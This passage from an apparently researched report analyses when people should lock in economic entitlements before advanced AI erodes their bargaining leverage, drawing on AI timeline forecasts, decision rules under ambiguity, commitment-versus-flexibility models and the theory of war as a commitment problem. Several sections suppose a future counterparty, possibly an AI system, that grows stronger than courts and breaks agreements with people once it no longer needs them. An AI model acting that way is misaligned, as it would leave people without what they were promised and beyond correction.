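The more serious objection to early deals is that people may make mistakes because they do not yet understand their own interests. This is different from buying fire insurance and never having a fire, which loses money but is not a mistake. Forethought imagines someone who gives up a claim on future resources because he cannot see why he would want so much, and later thinks of many uses for it. Most societies stop children from signing long-term employment contracts for a similar reason. Adults who make a bad deal today can usually earn some of the money back, but they could not do so in an economy where their labour was worth little.

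Forethought accepts much of this objection. It replies that a society can permit only some early deals, and can limit the damage by capping what people may stake and letting courts cancel deals that were unwise from the start. It would begin with the safest kinds of deal. It also suggests that early deals could settle who owns future resources but leave open how the owners use them.

That last suggestion answers the objection better for people who receive an entitlement than for people who sell one. Someone with a guaranteed income can go on thinking about what to do with it. But people also have to give something in return, and they may misjudge its value. If they traded the right to tax AI companies for shares, they might later find that the tax would have brought them more.

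## Deciding when no probabilities can be trusted

To apply the timing rule, the human side needs to know the chance that the bargaining window will close (h), the share of value that delay destroys (d) and the speed of learning (λ). Nobody has measured any of these. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are a poor substitute, because forecasters disagree by decades and human leverage may end at a different time from when a new capability arrives.

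### What forecasters are predicting

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert on its panel sees an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, have a median of 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

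The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company would choose such AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but one may happen, since the head of Anthropic has called for it and several rival companies have supported him.

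The panel answered in April and May, before METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, published the November report that did most to change the AI Futures authors' minds. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the company's redactions make checking harder.

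The same group, the AI Futures Project, has also revised its forecasts in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030 before the METR report and is now 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that progress is speeding up but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%.

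Past accuracy gives some reason to take the faster forecasts seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But 18 months is a short record, and it covers what AI can do, not what people can still bargain for.

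Persuading the experts to agree would not remove the uncertainty either. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and found that only about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, while the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why none of these dates is the end of leverage

Human leverage could continue after AGI arrives, because a highly capable AI may still depend on people. It could also end sooner, since on Mohseni's illustrative path people fall below their old standard of living long before AI can do without them. Researchers also disagree about whether automated AI research would transform the economy, which is why METR (2025) surveyed 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters on the question.

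Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thinks humanity could realistically pass that point in 2027, though he considers it unlikely. His estimate is closer to a forecast of leverage, but it covers humanity as a whole, and workers may lose their leverage before voters do.

The choice of forecast still matters a great deal to anyone who uses one as a stand-in for h. Suppose the human side assumes that the window closes when AI can do all desk work. In the worked case, if delay does no other harm, it can accept up to a 20% chance of closure while it waits for full learning. The panel's medians imply a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, so the human side could wait until then. Under the AI Futures forecast, the chance is 35% or more before 2028, so the human side should fix A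 today if full learning would take until then.

The timing rule requires a conditional forecast of how likely the counterparty is to stop bargaining if the human side waits three years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast could make waiting seem safer than it is, because people might choose to wait mainly when their position looks secure, and few chances to bargain would then be lost while they waited.

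### Outcomes missing from the list

Better forecasting would help only with outcomes that somebody has thought of. O'Keefe (2019), in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, calls outcomes uncertain when people know what could happen but not what will, indeterminate when they don't know what could happen, and unfamiliar when the future may be very unlike anything the negotiators know.

In the worked case, doubt about whether A or B will suit is ordinary uncertainty, which the parties could handle by writing terms for each result. The adviser who suspected that AI systems might own most of the assets had found a possibility missing from the list, and there may be others that nobody has found. Even an economy that someone had predicted in outline could be unfamiliar. For instance, if AI systems exchanged services directly and recorded no profits, nobody would know how to apply a contract that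 promised people a tenth of all profits.

O'Keefe's example is a long lease on a neon sign that becomes useless when a war brings restrictions on lighting at night. A renter who thinks of war can ask for a clause about it, but not for one about something he has never imagined. O'Keefe proposes legal tools that leave some decisions until people know more, though these don't help the human side decide whether to sign an agreement at all.

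### Worst cases and regrets

One way to decide without probabilities is the maxmin rule, which picks the choice whose worst result is best. Suppose that waiting would reveal for certain which of two designs, A or B, suits, but would reduce the entitlement's value by a tenth. Waiting then yields 90 if the window stays open and 0 if it closes. Fixing A now yields 100 if A suits and 50 if B does. Under the maxmin rule, the human side would fix A rather than wait, because fixing A guarantees at least 50. Fixing B also guarantees at least 50, so the rule can't determine which design to fix.

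Under the minimax regret rule, the human side should make the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result that any choice would have brought in the same circumstances. Here the best result is always 100, from fixing the right design. If the human side fixes A and B turns out to suit, its regret is 50. If it waits, its regret is 10 when the window stays open and 100 when the window closes. The largest regret is 50 for fixing a design now and 100 for waiting, so the rule again favors fixing one now.

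These answers assume that a wrong design is still worth something. Suppose instead that it is worth −50, so that people would be better off with no entitlement, perhaps because they traded a valuable tax for worthless shares.

| Value of a wrong design | Choice | Good result | Bad result | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fix A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | Wait | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
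| −50 | Fix A | 100 | −50 | −50 | 150 |
| −50 | Wait | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under both rules, the human side should now wait. If a wrong design is worth w, fixing A has a worst case of w and a largest regret of 100 − w, while waiting has a worst case of 0 and a largest regret of 100. With these numbers, both rules have the same threshold, so the human side should fix A if w is above zero and wait if it is below. If the counterparty would still give people something out of goodwill after the window closed, that amount would replace zero as the threshold.

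The decision therefore depends largely on whether a wrong entitlement is worse than none, and people can investigate that without forecasting AI. They can read a draft and ask what they would lose if its payments turned out to be worthless. A dividend that requires no concessions could hardly leave them worse off than having no entitlement, but an agreement in which they give up a tax power or the right to strike could.

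An expected-value calculation responds to the same fact more gradually. If the probability that A suits is 0.6 and a wrong design is worth −50, fixing A is worth 40, and waiting is worth more unless h is above about 56%. So someone who trusts those probabilities might still fix a potentially harmful design if the window were about to close, which neither of the other rules would allow.

### When people can agree on a range

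Complete ignorance is an extreme assumption. The two advisers who put the chance that A suits at 0.9 and 0.2 might both reject a chance of 0.01. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, developed a theory for such situations. In its simplest form, the decision-maker starts with the set of probabilities she considers plausible. She calculates the expected value of each choice under each probability and picks the choice whose lowest expected value is highest. If the set contains every possible probability, this is the same as comparing worst results.

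In the original case, where a wrong design is worth 50, suppose the chance of A is between 0.2 and 0.9. Fixing A is worth at least 60 and fixing B at least 55. If everyone agrees that h is 20%, waiting is worth 72, so the human side should wait. If h could be as high as 50%, waiting might be worth only 45, and the human side should fix A. Knowing a little about the probabilities can thus reverse the answer the human side would reach knowing nothing.

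The recommendation to wait when h is 20% is odd, though. The first adviser would rather fix A, and the second would rather fix B. Even tossing a coin to choose between A and B would be worth 75, whichever design suits. The rule leads to waiting because the decision-maker assesses A as if its chance of suiting were 0.2 and B as if A's chance were 0.9, two pessimistic assumptions that cannot both be true.

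*Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs this rule with a stricter test. Choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" only if the chosen option does at least as well under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the other's. In the worked case, fixing A passes the stricter test against waiting when h is at least one third, because waiting is then worth at most 60. If h is lower, neither choice beats the other under every probability, so a reasonable person could reject either.

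### Irreversible investment under ambiguity

The theory also applies to decisions about when to invest. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; final version in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki compare risk, where a firm knows the probabilities, with ambiguity, where it has only a set of plausible ones. They find that more risk makes an investment opportunity more valuable and more ambiguity makes it less valuable, but both give the firm a reason to wait.

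In their two-period example, which uses invented numbers and ignores interest, a firm with a patent can build a factory for 100, either now or next year. The factory would earn 40 this year, and next year either 160 in a boom or 40 in a slump. If a boom has a probability of 0.5, building now is worth 40 + 100 − 100 = 40. Waiting, and building only in a boom, is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, so the firm should build now.

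Suppose risk increases, so that the factory would earn 200 in a boom and nothing in a slump. Building now is still worth 40, but waiting is worth 50, so the firm should wait. Now suppose the earnings are the original ones, but the firm thinks the probability of a boom could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. It plans for 0.3, which makes building now worth 16 and waiting worth 18. The firm waits again, but the opportunity is worth 18 instead of 40.

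In the full model, the investor acts as if the investment's growth rate were α − κσ instead of α, where κ measures ambiguity and σ is the volatility. In the earlier example where value had to reach twice the cost, the investor needed a yearly income of 8% of the cost before investing. Setting κ to 0.1 in the same formula raises the required income to about 9.5%, so the investor waits longer.

Ambiguity favours waiting in this model partly because a firm that never builds gets zero whatever the probabilities are, and it keeps its patent while it waits. People who put off an entitlement have no such protection, so the effect of ambiguity depends on which probability is in doubt. If A is known to be 60% likely to suit but h could be anything from 0 to 20%, fixing A is worth 80 and waiting could be worth as little as 72. If h is known to be 5% but the chance that A suits could be anything from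 20% to 90%, waiting is worth 85.5 and fixing A could be worth as little as 60. A cautious human side should therefore fix the entitlement early if it mainly distrusts forecasts of its leverage, and wait if it mainly distrusts forecasts of which design will suit.

### Who writes the list

One criticism of Nishimura and Ozaki's approach is that it replaces the firm's best estimate with the worst case. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* points out that the estimate then depends only on which outcomes the analyst considers possible. Evidence that the worst outcome is unlikely does not change the estimate unless the analyst rules that outcome out.

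Adding a single outcome to the worked case can change which choice is best under maxmin. Suppose an adviser adds an outcome in which AI systems own almost everything, so that fixing either design yields −10 and waiting yields 0. The worst case of fixing A falls from 50 to −10, and under maxmin the human side should now wait, however improbable the new outcome is. An opponent of early agreements could block any of them by describing one disaster that the agreement would make slightly worse.

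Minimax regret is less vulnerable to this trick. Fixing A has a regret of only 10 in the new outcome, so its largest regret remains 50. But regret depends on which choices are listed. Suppose someone proposes a risky strike for a larger entitlement, which would yield 190 if the counterparty kept bargaining and −10 if it stopped. The largest regret for fixing A rises to 140, because A yields only 50 if bargaining continues, when the strike would yield 190. The largest regret is still 100 for waiting and is 110 for the strike. Under this rule, the human side should now wait, even though it rejects the strike and the results of fixing A and waiting have not changed.

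A defender of these rules can reply that expected value also depends on a list of outcomes, since an outcome nobody has thought of receives no probability. With a worst-case rule, anyone can at least see which outcome decided the matter and challenge it. The list also need not include everything imaginable. Nishimura and Ozaki consider only probabilities within a set distance of the firm's original estimate, so a wild possibility cannot dominate the result. This reply only partly succeeds, because someone has to choose that distance, and leaving out a disaster as too far-fetched requires a rough judgement of its probability.

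### Plans that do acceptably in many scenarios

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, puts less weight on any single scenario. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of scenarios and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan and test it again, aiming for one that does acceptably in most of the scenarios, even if another plan would do better in the scenario that seems most likely.

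A small version can be worked out by hand. Let the chance that A suits be 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, let h be 0, 20% or 50%, and let delay reduce the entitlement's value by 0, 10% or 20%. Combining these values gives 27 scenarios. Suppose the human side finds an expected value of at least 60 acceptable.

| Value of a wrong design | Scenarios in which fixing A is acceptable | Scenarios in which waiting is acceptable |
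|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 18 |
| −50 | 9 | 18 |

The counts depend on which values the analyst tries, so they are not probabilities. They also depend on the standard. If people would settle for 40, waiting would be acceptable in all 27 scenarios. The pattern of failures is more informative, since waiting fails only when h is 50%, and a potentially harmful A fails unless its chance of suiting is 0.9. If a tenth is lost to delay, waiting is acceptable up to an h of one third, and the potentially harmful A is acceptable from a chance of about 0.73. Advisers who put h at 5% and 25% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because waiting is acceptable at both.

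Mowshowitz applies a similar test to plans for AI in general. He rejects any plan that would take too long if the decisive events came in 2027, and any plan that assumes they will come then and has no fallback if they don't. When a wrong design can do harm, both choices in the worked case fail such a test, because fixing A fails if B is the right design, and waiting fails if the window closes. An analyst would then look for a third plan, such as fixing a guaranteed minimum and leaving the rest open.

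## Choosing how much to fix and how much to leave open

A floor is a guaranteed minimum that leaves everything above it open to later choice. It gives people something secure while they learn which entitlements suit the new economy. How high the floor should be depends on who will decide the rest, because a later decision-maker may know more than people do now but may also want something different.

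### Good plans that a later government abandons

A government's plan can fail even when the government acts in good faith and thinks ahead. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody build. If people knew it would never put up dams there, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people who foresee this build the houses. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but few people would invest in inventions if they expected that.

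Kydland and Prescott prove the point with two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ what people do, and S the value of the whole outcome to society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. By the time the government chooses π₂, however, x₁ has already happened. The government therefore takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

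A government that could bind itself at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁).

This term measures how the expectation of π₂ changes what people do in the first period, and what that change is worth. The two choices agree only if the term is zero. Economists call this disagreement time inconsistency. Even a later government that carefully considers the whole future has no reason to consider how expectations of its choice affected what people have already done. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even when households are identical and their interests don't conflict.

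An entitlement can run into the same problem. Suppose a company can spend 60 on a data centre that will earn 100, and a legislature promises to take 30 of the earnings for a public dividend. The company builds because it expects a profit of 10. Once it has spent the 60, the legislature could take 90 and the company would still keep the data centre running. If the company expects this, it won't build and the public will get nothing. Leaving the tax rate open can therefore hurt the people who would benefit from a high one, even when they have enough leverage to get it.

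### What a later decision-maker may know

Fixing everything in advance would solve this problem, but it would also prevent anyone from using new information. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study how to balance the two. In their model, a person divides her money, say 100 units, between spending now (c) and saving (k). Her present need for money, θ, varies, and she learns it only when the time comes to spend. When she plans ahead, she wants to maximise

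θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W are the values she places on spending and saving. When the time comes, she is tempted to spend more and maximises

θU(c) + βW(k)

instead. The weight β is at most 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation. (Earlier formulas used θ and β for other quantities.)

The difficulty comes from having both a bias and a need that nobody else can observe. If a court could verify her need, she could sign a contract that set the right savings for each level of need, leaving herself no choice. If β were 1, she would feel no temptation and could leave herself every choice.

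Amador and colleagues find that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of savings. A tempted person with need θ wants to spend what she would have planned for a need of θ/β. If β is 0.8 and her need is 1.3, she wants to spend as if it were about 1.6. If needs never exceed 1.5, no real need could justify that much spending, so she loses nothing by ruling it out in advance.

Suppose all needs between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely. The minimum binds everyone whose need is above some cut-off θₚ, and under the paper's formula θₚ/β must equal the average need of the people it binds. That average is (θₚ + 1.5)/2, so

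θₚ = 1.5β/(2 − β).

If β is 0.8, the cut-off is 1.0 and the minimum binds the upper half. If β is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.5, which is the lowest possible need, so the minimum binds everyone.

The table shows the savings that result when β is 0.8 and both U and W are logarithmic.

| Need | Planned savings | Savings with free choice | Savings with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
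| 1.0 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 1.25 | 44.4 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| 1.5 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 44.4 |

The minimum of 44.4 is right for a need of 1.25, the average among the people it binds. Someone with a need of 1.5 has to save more than she planned, and someone with a need below 1.25 still saves too little. With these numbers, the minimum is better than free choice, which is better than fixing everyone's savings at 50. If β falls to 0.5, fixing savings at 50 becomes the best rule.

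### When a minimum is not enough

A minimum is always part of the best restriction in the paper, but it is the whole of it only under a condition on how common each need is. If f(θ) is the density of needs and F(θ) the share of people with needs up to θ, then

(1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

must increase with θ up to the cut-off. This holds if needs do not become rare too abruptly as they get larger. With β at 0.8, the density may fall by up to about 6% for each 1% increase in need, and with β at 0.5 by up to about 3%. The condition holds in the example because the density doesn't fall at all.

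Amador and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the planner can do better by also ruling out some choices above the minimum. People who would have made those choices must then save either more or less than they wanted. The planner gains if enough of them save more, which happens when the smaller needs in that range are much more common than the larger ones.

The result also requires an upper limit on needs. Amador and colleagues find that if needs follow a Pareto distribution, which has no such limit, complete freedom is best when extreme needs are common enough. In an AI-run economy, a war or an engineered pandemic might justify spending far more than anyone had planned for, so a floor that allowed no exception for such an emergency could do harm.

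One way to allow exceptions is to charge for them. In *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, Ambrus and Egorov show that the early withdrawal penalties commonly charged by banks and retirement plans can be part of the best contract, even though they waste some of the saver's money. This corrects Amador and colleagues, who had concluded from the same model that the best arrangement never wastes money when only two levels of need are possible. Suppose a saver might, on rare occasions, face an emergency that would take all her savings. A rule that some savings must remain can't be used to discourage her from inventing an emergency, because she would need that money in a real one. A fee would discourage her and still let her withdraw the rest. An entitlement could put the fee to use by paying it to the people whose income falls.

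Another way is to check the claim. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, find that if audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause that lets the decision-maker exceed the limit after an audit. For example, a counterparty might be allowed to pay less than the floor only if independent auditors confirmed an emergency. If audits are expensive, checking every claim may cost more than it saves.

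### Needs that last for years

The basic model treats each period's need as unrelated to the last, but an electricity shortage in an AI-run economy might last for years. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, Halac and Yared (2014) study a government that tends to overspend and whose needs persist. Eighty countries had fiscal rules limiting public deficits, debt or spending in 2009, up from seven in 1990.

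Under the rule that is best at the start, heavy spending this year relaxes next year's limit too far. A government with a real emergency loses little from this, since the emergency will probably continue and justify high spending next year. A government that only pretends to have an emergency loses more, because next year's government will probably be free to overspend in normal times. The prospect of too little discipline next year therefore discourages false claims this year.

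But by next year the threat has had its effect, and everyone would prefer to restore the limit. The rule itself now has the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. After a long run of high needs, the rule can also force the government to borrow as much as it can. If each government may rewrite the rule for its own period, the best it can do is set a simple debt limit based on current debt and the previous period's need.

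An entitlement could copy the complicated rule, for instance by lowering next year's floor whenever the counterparty claims an emergency this year. But that makes sense only if people trust everyone involved not to change the rule. Otherwise, a simple floor is safer, even though it makes less use of what the counterparty knows.

### From savers to entitlements

The tempted saver corresponds to whoever will hold power over the entitlement, such as a future government, a company's board or an AI system. Amador and colleagues similarly apply their model to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. The best constitution then caps public spending, which guarantees citizens a minimum to keep for themselves.

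Suppose a future decision-maker divides 100 units of output between people's income and other uses, such as new data centres. It knows the value of those other uses (θ) better than anyone does today, but it gives people's income only a fraction β of the weight that people would give it. With the same numbers as before, if β is 0.8, people should demand a floor of about 44 and leave the rest to the decision-maker. If β is 0.5, they should fix their income at 50. People should therefore leave less discretion to a decision-maker that gives their interests less weight.

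Removing discretion can also leave people worse off. If the other uses turn out to have little value (a need of 0.5), people would want 67 units, and a decision-maker with β at 0.8 would give them about 62. With income fixed at 50, they get about 12 units less than that.

Halac and Yared suggest that β can also be read as the chance that today's policymaker will still be in government later. A minister who expects to leave office will undervalue benefits that arrive afterward, even if she is no greedier than the voters. People who want an entitlement should therefore consider both how much its managers care and how long they will stay.

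The estimate of β can be rough. Amador and colleagues also study a version of their model in which people can partly resist temptation. They find that the best restriction still includes a minimum, even if nobody knows in advance how strong the temptation will be. An unnecessary floor does little harm, because a generous decision-maker can always pay more.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most serious difference is that Amador and colleagues assume somebody enforces the minimum. If β falls below 0.5 in the example, the best rule still gives people exactly 50, even if the decision-maker cares almost nothing about them. Assuming enforcement is reasonable in their model, where a saver might put money into an account that she can't open until a set date. It isn't reasonable when the counterparty may become stronger than any court.

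*Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) drops this assumption. It cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures showing that governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time. In its model, society can penalize a government that breaks its limit, but the penalties have a maximum and also hurt society. When they are too weak to enforce the ideal limit, the best rule sets a looser one and imposes the maximum penalty for any breach. If very large spending needs are also rare enough, society should accept that the government will sometimes break the limit and incur the penalty.

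A lower floor can be worth more to people than a higher one. Suppose a counterparty would voluntarily pay people 10, and breaking an agreement would cost it 15. It will honour a floor of 25, because the extra 15 is no more than the penalty. But if the floor is 40, the counterparty does better to break the agreement, and people get only 10. If the penalty later shrinks to 5, the highest floor it will honour is 15. People who expect their leverage to fall should therefore base the floor on the penalties they expect to be able to impose later, rather than on today's.

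Another difference is that the saver's early plan is correct by definition, while people who write an entitlement today may be wrong about what they will need. The saver's later self departs from her plan only because of temptation. If a later legislature wants different terms because it understands the economy better, that is a reason to give it more discretion. The model supports restricting a legislature that cares less about people, but it doesn't support restricting one just because it knows more.

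### A floor in the worked case

In the worked case, fixing design A now is worth 80. If delay reduces the entitlement's value by a tenth, waiting for full learning yields 90 and is better only if the closing risk h is below about 11%.

Now suppose the human side can secure a floor worth 40 today, whichever economy arrives, and bargain for the rest later. Assume the floor counts towards the later total, which is still 90. Waiting is then worth

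90(1 − h) + 40h = 90 − 50h.

This is more than 80 as long as h is below 20%. The floor nearly doubles the acceptable risk because people keep 40 if the window closes, so a larger floor allows a longer wait.

| Floor secured now | Highest acceptable closing risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 60 | 33% |

The floor also helps when nobody trusts the probabilities. In the earlier test with 27 scenarios, waiting was acceptable in 18 and failed whenever h was 50%. With a floor of 40, waiting is worth at least 60 in all 27, so it always meets the standard, even if a wrong design would do harm. The more cautious rules, maxmin and minimax regret, still favour fixing A if a wrong design is worth 50. Maxmin does so because fixing A guarantees 50 and waiting guarantees only 40. The floor would have to exceed 50 to reverse either answer.

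These figures assume that people give up nothing for the floor. If getting it requires a concession that reduces the later total from 90 to 85, the acceptable closing risk falls back to about 11%, the same as without a floor. If waiting provides a signal that is right 80% of the time instead of full learning, the floor raises the acceptable risk only from about 1% to about 2%, because people then gain so little by waiting.

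A floor might also affect the later bargaining. In the first section's example, the disagreement points were 60 for the counterparty and 20 for the human side, and the human side got 30 from an agreement. If the counterparty owed people a floor of 10 even when talks failed, the disagreement points would become 50 and 30, and the human side would get 40, a gain equal to the full value of the floor. But voters with a modest guaranteed income might lose interest in the harder fight for the rest, which this calculation leaves out.

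The floor must keep its value however the economy develops. A promise of company shares worth 40 today would lose value if profits later moved elsewhere. A guaranteed quantity of food, housing and electricity would hold its value better, although it could become meagre in a much richer economy. That is less of a problem if people can still bargain for what was left open.

### Guardrails on early deals

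As one safeguard for early deals, Forethought proposes a demanding test that would admit only people who understood the deal and its stakes. This could work for a private wager on future wealth. It is less useful for an entitlement that covers a whole country, because a government can't test every citizen before it amends the constitution. Forethought also concedes that people would argue over how demanding the test should be, as they do for organ donation and euthanasia.

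Another safeguard would cap the share of a future claim that anyone may commit, for example at 10%. The cap works like a floor, because people are certain to keep the other 90% of their claim. But it also limits useful insurance. In the earlier example, a citizen with a 10% chance of 1,000 units and a 90% chance of 10 valued that gamble the same as a guaranteed 16. If everyone pooled a tenth of whatever they received and split it equally, the losers would end up with about 20 units and the winners with about 911. That gamble is worth a guaranteed 29, whereas pooling everything would give each person 109.

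Courts could also cancel deals that people should never have made. They can already do so for duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests broadening these grounds and adding clauses that would let a future AI model void a deal if it found the original reasoning poor. The court or model would have to decide whether the deal was foolish when it was made or merely turned out badly. In the worked case, such a clause would not help someone who fixed A and later found that B suited them, because A was the better choice on the evidence available at the time.

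People would need a clause that let them change designs after bad luck. Suppose a court would replace an unsuitable A with B half the time. Fixing A today would then be worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50) = 90

instead of 80. But a counterparty that had to pay would want an exit as well. If the same clause gave it more than about an 11% chance of escaping altogether, people would do better without the clause. They should therefore try to reserve the right to reopen terms for themselves, or at least prevent the other side from using it to go below the floor.

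### Lessons from the Russian vouchers

The Russian voucher scheme described in the first section gave everyone an equal share of the wealth and let the holders decide almost everything else. That was a lot to leave to people who had never owned shares, and many soon sold cheaply.

Forethought presents the episode as a failure of understanding, and a test or waiting period might have helped people who did not know what their vouchers were worth. But some sellers may have known the value and needed money for food. In the savings model, such sellers would have a large θ, and a complete ban on sales would have made them worse off. An observer could not easily have distinguished desperate sellers from misinformed ones.

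Suppose a voucher would eventually be worth 100, but its holder could sell it today for only 5. If the government let people sell no more than a tenth of their voucher, each seller would get 0.5 now and keep a claim eventually worth 90. The cap would protect someone who underestimated the voucher's value, but it would do little for someone who needed the full 5 to get through the winter. A regular cash payment that nobody could sell in advance would serve both better, provided it started at once and kept pace with prices.

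A ban on selling can also make the government's promises more believable. Suppose a government lets people sell their shares and warns that it will not support anyone who does. If many sell and fall into poverty, a humane government will help them anyway. People who expect this help have less reason to keep their shares, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect the government to build dams.

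Forethought's brief account does not show how much of the later concentration of wealth came from these cheap sales. Insiders might have gained control in other ways even if everyone had kept their vouchers. The episode is evidence that equal shares at the start don't guarantee equal shares later, but it is weaker evidence for any particular limit on selling.

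## Checking whether an early agreement will hold

An entitlement is worth only what the counterparty delivers. A counterparty that needs people now may sign generous terms, then break them once it no longer does. People who expect this have less reason to sign, even if the terms would suit both sides. This is a commitment problem, because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. In the flood-plain example, by contrast, the government went back on its plan without having gained any power.

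### Why a rising party's promises count for little

Political scientists worked out the problem to explain wars. Because war is destructive, there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting, yet they sometimes fail to agree on one. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains this without assuming hatred or mistaken beliefs. In its model, a rising state and a declining one divide something valuable every year. Each year the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as the other would concede rather than fight. Before then, the most it can do to keep the peace is to demand nothing. If the declining state expects to lose enough power, even that is too little, and it attacks before it weakens to avoid the terms it would have to accept later. It may do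 this even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two sides share 100 units a year, and a unit next year is worth 0.9 today, so 1 unit every year from now on is worth 10. A fight would decide who gets everything, but would destroy a fifth of output for good. The declining side would win with a probability of 60% this year and 20% from next year on. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 80 × 10 = 480 to it. From next year, the rising side could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year from a fight, so it cannot credibly promise to leave the other more than 36. Even if it hands over all 100 units this year, the declining side gets only

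100 + 0.9 × 36 × 10 = 424.

The declining side fights, although an even split every year would have brought each of them 500.

Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that, in general, bargaining fails when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus from peace. In the example, the rising side would get 320 from fighting now, while the prospect of fighting next year is worth 576 today. That shift of 256 exceeds the surplus, which is 1,000 − 480 − 320 = 200. A slower shift leaves more time for compensation. If the declining side's chance of winning fell to 40% next year and 20% the year after, the rising side could hand over everything for two years. That would be worth about 482 to the declining side, just enough to prevent the fight because it would get 480 from fighting now.

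Fearon finds the same logic in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy, so the promise was not worth making.

He also describes a way out, in which a rising state gives away or limits some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting a rival gain territory to match their own gains. An AI company could similarly give the public control of some of the data centres it depends on. That would reassure people more than a promise of future dividends, because the company would still need their cooperation after it had grown.

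The opposite mistake is to give up leverage in exchange for an entitlement. Powell discusses bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. If each concession only slightly weakens the side that makes it, the other side can keep asking for a little more, and resistance may never be worthwhile. A public that approves one automated power station at a time in exchange for small payments could lose its leverage this way. Powell finds that a fight becomes likely only if one concession shifts power abruptly, as losing a mountain pass might.

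A counterparty that is certain to become stronger might still break an agreement early. In these models the rising side has every reason to keep the peace while it grows, but Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

### Asking for rights instead of payments

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson applied similar reasoning to democracy in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their account, European elites in the nineteenth century faced occasional threats of revolution. The elites could promise to share their wealth, but once the unrest had passed they would have no reason to keep paying. Giving poorer people the vote was more credible because it gave them a lasting say over taxes. A group whose power is temporary should ask for political rights that outlast it,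 since the other side can withdraw a promised payment.

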